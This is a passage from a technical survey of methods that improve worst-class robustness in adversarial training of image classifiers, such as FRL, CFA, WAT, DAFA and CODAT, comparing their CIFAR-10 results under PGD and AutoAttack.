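| FRL, both | 83.0 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 30.5 |

The full FRL method improved both average and worst-class robust accuracy over PGD training. Compared with TRADES, it gained 8 points on the worst class but lost 3.4 points on average. TRADES is the fairer comparison because FRL uses the same penalty.

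### Should weak classes face larger or smaller attacks?

CFA, by Wei, Wang and colleagues, trains weak classes against smaller perturbations, the opposite of FRL. The team first trained eight CIFAR-10 networks with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and tested them all at 8/255. Around the epochs with the best overall robustness, training budgets above 8/255 helped the strong classes but hurt birds, cats and deer. Near the end of training, larger budgets helped every class.

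They attribute the late gains to less robust overfitting, a stage of adversarial training in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Since developers can avoid most of this by stopping early, CFA sets each class's budget to suit the best epochs:

$$\varepsilon_k = (\lambda + t_k)\,\varepsilon$$

Here t is the class's robust accuracy on the training images in the last epoch, and λ is 0.5 for PGD training. With ε at 8/255, a class with 30% robust accuracy trains against changes of up to 6.4/255, and a class with 80% trains against changes of up to 10.4/255. If a class's budget is too small, t rises and the budget grows again. With TRADES, CFA adjusts β by a similar rule.

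CFA also averages the network's weights over many epochs to reduce the swings in worst-class accuracy from one epoch to the next. It skips any epoch in which worst-class accuracy on held-out images is below 20%. The held-out set has only about 100 images per class, so whether an epoch near the threshold is included often depends on chance.

Lee and colleagues tested larger margins for weak classes as one part of their method, described below. The table shows how worst-class accuracy changed in each experiment when only the margins varied by class. The two teams used different attacks, so we can compare only the direction of the changes.

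| Base method | Smaller margins for weak classes (CFA) | Larger margins for weak classes (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | +2.7 points | −3.0 points |
| TRADES | +0.8 points | +2.3 points |

With PGD training, smaller margins helped but larger ones hurt. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because PGD training uses only perturbed images. If those are far from the originals, the model may assign the region around the clean image to a third class. Clean accuracy on the worst class fell from 64.6% to 54.9%, which fits this explanation. TRADES also trains on the clean image, which protects that region. When Lee and colleagues trained on random blends of the clean and perturbed images instead, larger margins raised worst-class accuracy by about two points.

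### Training on the worst class directly

FRL and CFA adjust training settings in response to class accuracies. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, make the worst class the goal of training:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{k} \; L_k(\theta)$$

Here L is the loss under attack for class k, and the overall average counts as one more "class". Training only on whichever class is currently worst would make the network jump from one class to the next, so WAT uses the Hedge algorithm, a standard method for repeated games. It gives every class a weight that depends on its total loss on held-out images over all epochs so far:

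$$w_k \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{\text{epochs}} L_k\Big)$$

If cats have a loss of 2.0 in every epoch and automobiles 0.8, then after ten epochs the weight of cats is 3.3 times that of automobiles with η at 0.1, and about 400 times with η at 0.5. Pethick and colleagues' method, which appeared in the section on precision, is based on a similar game.

A 2025 method, class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), replaces the game with a formula. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* considers every set of class weights that is not too far from equal and derives the one with the highest total loss. With K classes, the result is:

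$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{L_k - \bar L}{s}\right)$$

Here L̄ is the mean of the class losses, s is their standard deviation, and η limits how unequal the weights may be. With η at 0.25, a class whose loss is two standard deviations above the mean counts double, and a class one standard deviation below it counts half. Training with these weights is the same as minimising the mean class loss plus √η times the standard deviation, so CODAT is adversarial training with a penalty on unequal class losses.

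The formula holds only while no weight is negative. With η at 0.25, a class more than two standard deviations below the mean would get a negative weight, and training would push the network to do worse on it. CODAT also calculates the class losses from batches of 128 images, about 13 per class on CIFAR-10, so part of the inequality it penalises is noise.

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) also treats each class as a group and trains against the most damaging mixture of groups. Its method, FAAL, uses a different distance measure to limit the mixtures and finds the worst mixture numerically.

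### Distances between classes

The methods so far decide how much to help a class from its own accuracy or loss. Lee and colleagues' method, DAFA, also considers which other classes it resembles. Write pᵢ(j) for the average probability that the network gives to label j on images of class i. For each pair of classes, DAFA takes weight from the easier class and gives it to the harder one:

$$\text{weight moved} = \lambda \; p_{\text{hard}}(\text{easy}) \; p_{\text{easy}}(\text{easy})$$

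Suppose there are only three classes, with these average probabilities:

| True class | Cat | Dog | Truck | Final weight with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.33 |
| Dog | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Truck | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Every class starts with a weight of 1. Dogs lose 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 of that weight to cats. Trucks lose 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 to cats and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 to dogs. Dogs lose the most weight, even though trucks are the strongest class, because the network confuses cats with dogs. This method is a systematic version of the change that Tian and colleagues made by hand.

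DAFA calculates the weights after 70 of 110 epochs and uses them to scale both the loss on clean images and the margin. Most of the benefit comes from scaling the loss. Scaling only the loss raised worst-class accuracy from 21.3% to 28.1%, scaling only the margin raised it to 23.6%, and scaling both raised it to 30.5%.

*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* also works with confusions between classes. It penalises the spectral norm of the table of error rates under attack, which is the largest factor by which the table, used as a matrix, can stretch a vector. This norm is never below the average error rate. The two are equal when errors are spread evenly over all pairs of classes, and the norm is higher when errors are concentrated in a few pairs. The penalty doesn't single out the class that does worst on the training images, which is useful because a different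 class may be weakest on new ones.

BAT (balance adversarial training) is designed to make all classes equally hard to attack and to make the classifier mistake attacked images for each wrong class equally often.

### Changing the labels or the training images

Training labels normally give the correct class a probability of 1. A soft label gives it less, for example 0.8, and divides the rest among the other classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* compares two ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. The first used labels of 0.8 for every class, while the second used 0.95 for the hard classes and 0.65 for the easy ones. Under PGD, the second network was more accurate on the two hardest classes (30.2% versus 24.2%, and 39.1% versus 30.9%), and its average accuracy was almost the same (52.4% versus 52.1%).

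The gain on the hard classes is probably real, because PGD tends to fail on networks with evenly spread probabilities, and these classes had sharper labels. But the softer labels on the easy classes may have weakened the attack there, so the measured average robustness could be too high.

The full method uses this idea in distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". It sharpens the teacher's outputs for classes the student does badly on and softens them for the others.

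*FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies distillation without the original training data. A generator produces artificial images, and FERD makes more of them for the classes that are easiest to attack. It also spreads the attacks used in training over all the wrong labels. With a MobileNet-v2 student on CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy was higher than an earlier method's by 15.1 points under FGSM, 2.7 under PGD, 3.4 under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 6.4 under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is a much better measure of the real improvement than the FGSM figure, which the paper puts first.

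Concentrating on hard images instead of hard classes hasn't worked as well. In Tian and colleagues' tests, one such method, MART, had 26.3% accuracy on cats under Temperature-PGD, almost the same as the 26.2% with TRADES. Wei, Wang and colleagues tested FAT, which adapts the strength of the attack to each image. Its worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.2%, below the 20.1% of plain PGD training.

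### How the methods compare

Four teams have compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10, all with a ResNet-18 or a close variant and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-class accuracy, in per cent. Lee and colleagues used Adaptive Auto Attack, a different attack from AutoAttack, so comparisons are fair only within a column. CFA here means CFA applied to TRADES.

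| Method | Lee and colleagues, Adaptive Auto Attack | Li and Liu, AutoAttack | Wei, Wang and colleagues, AutoAttack | *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.7 / 18.3 | – | 46.7 / 20.1 | 47.0 / 18.8 |
| TRADES | 49.8 / 21.3 | 48.6 / 21.7 | 48.3 / 21.7 | 49.5 / 24.5 |
| Cost-sensitive training | – | 40.3 / 29.2 | – | – |
| FRL | 44.7 / 25.8 | 45.9 / 26.1 | 45.9 / 25.4 | 46.1 / 26.4 |
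| BAT | 45.9 / 17.8 | – | – | 44.9 / 21.9 |
| CFA | 50.8 / 27.6 | – | 50.1 / 26.5 | – |
| Pethick and colleagues | – | – | – | 43.0 / 22.1 |
| WAT | 46.3 / 28.6 | 46.0 / 30.1 | – | 46.8 / 30.9 |
| DAFA | 49.1 / 30.5 | – | – | – |
| CODAT | – | – | – | 46.6 / 32.3 |

FRL's worst-class accuracy is between 25% and 27% in all four columns, and none of the teams that reported these results developed FRL. WAT beats FRL on the worst class in all three columns that include both. This agreement between teams is better evidence than any team's result for its own method. DAFA and CODAT have the highest worst-class accuracy in their columns, but the only available test of each is by its developers. CODAT leads WAT by 1.4 points, or 14 images out of 1,000, which is within the usual variation between training runs.

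Benz and colleagues' cost-sensitive training weights classes by their robust accuracy. Of the methods Li and Liu compared, it makes accuracy the most even across classes, but mostly by lowering it on the strong ones. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the variance in its accuracy between classes was less than a fifth of WAT's, but WAT was more accurate both on average and on the worst class.

The results are much weaker on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues measured a worst-class accuracy of 1.3% for TRADES and 2.3% for DAFA, a difference of one image in 100. On STL-10, DAFA raised worst-class accuracy from 7.7% to 10.7%, while FRL, CFA, BAT and WAT left it about the same or lowered it.

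### Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* tested the same CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack, and most of the gains over PGD training remained.

| Method | Worst class, PGD (%) | Worst class, AutoAttack (%) | Gain under PGD (points) | Gain under AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 22.0 | 18.8 | – | – |
| TRADES | 28.5 | 24.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
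| FRL | 30.6 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| BAT | 26.1 | 21.9 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Pethick and colleagues | 32.3 | 22.1 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| WAT | 36.3 | 30.9 | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| CODAT | 37.3 | 32.3 | 15.3 | 13.5 |

The exception is Pethick and colleagues' method, which loses two thirds of its gain. It would have ranked above FRL if tested only with PGD. BAT has a similar problem on SVHN, where its average accuracy was 41.6% under PGD but only 24.6% under AutoAttack. The accuracy of PGD training fell less, from 53.2% to 47.3%. BAT's 17-point drop suggests that it partly masks the gradients on that dataset.

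All the comparisons above use L∞ changes, so they don't show whether a network that classifies cats more robustly under L∞ changes also does so under L1 changes or rotations. Wei, Wang and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other norms, but their CIFAR-10 results don't test this.

Nothing in the mathematics prevents training for weak classes and several perturbation types together. For L∞, L2 and L1, the goal would be:

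$$\min_\theta \; \max_k \; \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{class } k} \;\; \max_{\delta \,\in\, \Delta_\infty \cup \Delta_2 \cup \Delta_1} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here nₖ is the number of training images in class k. The attacks could come from max training or MSD, and the class weights from WAT's rule. The weights would have to be based on losses under all three attack types, because weights based on L∞ alone might help the wrong class under L1. None of the experiments in this section used this combination, so they don't show whether the drawbacks of the two kinds of training would add up.

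### Does average robustness have to fall?

Researchers disagree about this. Li and Liu conclude from their experiments that average and worst-class robustness trade off, and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* takes the same view. Wei, Wang and colleagues say that CFA improves both. Their results under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs, include a useful control:

| Training | Average (%) | Worst class (%) |
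|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.7 | 20.1 |
| PGD training with ordinary weight averaging | 49.6 | 21.3 |
| PGD training with CFA | 50.1 | 24.4 |
| TRADES | 48.3 | 21.7 |
| TRADES with ordinary weight averaging | 49.7 | 24.2 |
| TRADES with CFA | 50.1 | 26.5 |

Most of the improvement in the average comes from weight averaging, which doesn't depend on class and would probably help other methods too. Beyond the gain from weight averaging, CFA added 0.4 to 0.5 points to the average and 2.3 to 3.1 points to the worst class. So training can modestly improve the weakest class without lowering the average.

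Larger gains do seem to involve a trade-off. WAT and DAFA each have a setting for how strongly they favour weak classes, and both teams varied it. The attacks are the same as in the main comparison.

| WAT, η | Average (%) | Worst class (%) | DAFA, λ | Average (%) | Worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 48.64 | 21.7 | None (TRADES) | 49.80 | 21.3 |
| 0.01 | 47.65 | 22.6 | 0.5 | 49.52 | 26.1 |
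| 0.05 | 47.05 | 28.1 | 1.0 | 49.05 | 30.5 |
| 0.1 | 46.04 | 30.1 | 1.5 | 48.36 | 32.0 |
| 0.5 | 43.98 | 31.1 | 2.0 | 47.39 | 29.3 |

Except at WAT's weakest setting, these results follow the pattern in the two-class model, where the first gains on the worst class lower average accuracy only slightly and later gains lower it more. Raising WAT's η from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered average accuracy by two points and raised worst-class accuracy by one. DAFA's strongest setting lowered both, perhaps because it took so much from the neighbouring classes that one of them became the weakest.

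The baseline also affects how large the trade-off looks. Compared with PGD training, CODAT gained 13.5 points on the worst class and lost only 0.4 on the average across classes. Compared with TRADES in the same tests, it gained 7.8 and lost 3.0.

Some papers combine the two changes into one score. Li and Liu's score, ρ, adds the relative change in worst-class accuracy to the relative change in average accuracy:

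$$\rho = \frac{\text{worst}_{\text{new}} - \text{worst}_{\text{old}}}{\text{worst}_{\text{old}}} + \frac{\text{average}_{\text{new}} - \text{average}_{\text{old}}}{\text{average}_{\text{old}}}$$

Because this score uses relative changes, it works badly when the old worst-class accuracy is close to zero. On CIFAR-100, a version of FRL raised worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is one more image classified correctly, and scored 0.90 despite a lower average accuracy. WAT raised worst-class accuracy by 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but scored only 0.33. The score in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* also uses relative changes and has the same flaw. Reporting average and worst-class accuracy separately avoids the problem.

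A larger network sometimes raises both the average and the worst-class figure without treating any class specially. When Lee and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 with a wide ResNet, TRADES improved from 49.8% to 54.0% on average and from 21.3% to 26.2% on the worst class. But in Li and Liu's tests, a wide ResNet raised the average by 2.6 points and lowered the worst class by 0.8. The class methods still helped the worst class on these larger networks. DAFA raised it by 8.0 points and lowered the average by 1.0, while WAT raised it by 9.8 points and lowered the average by 2.1.
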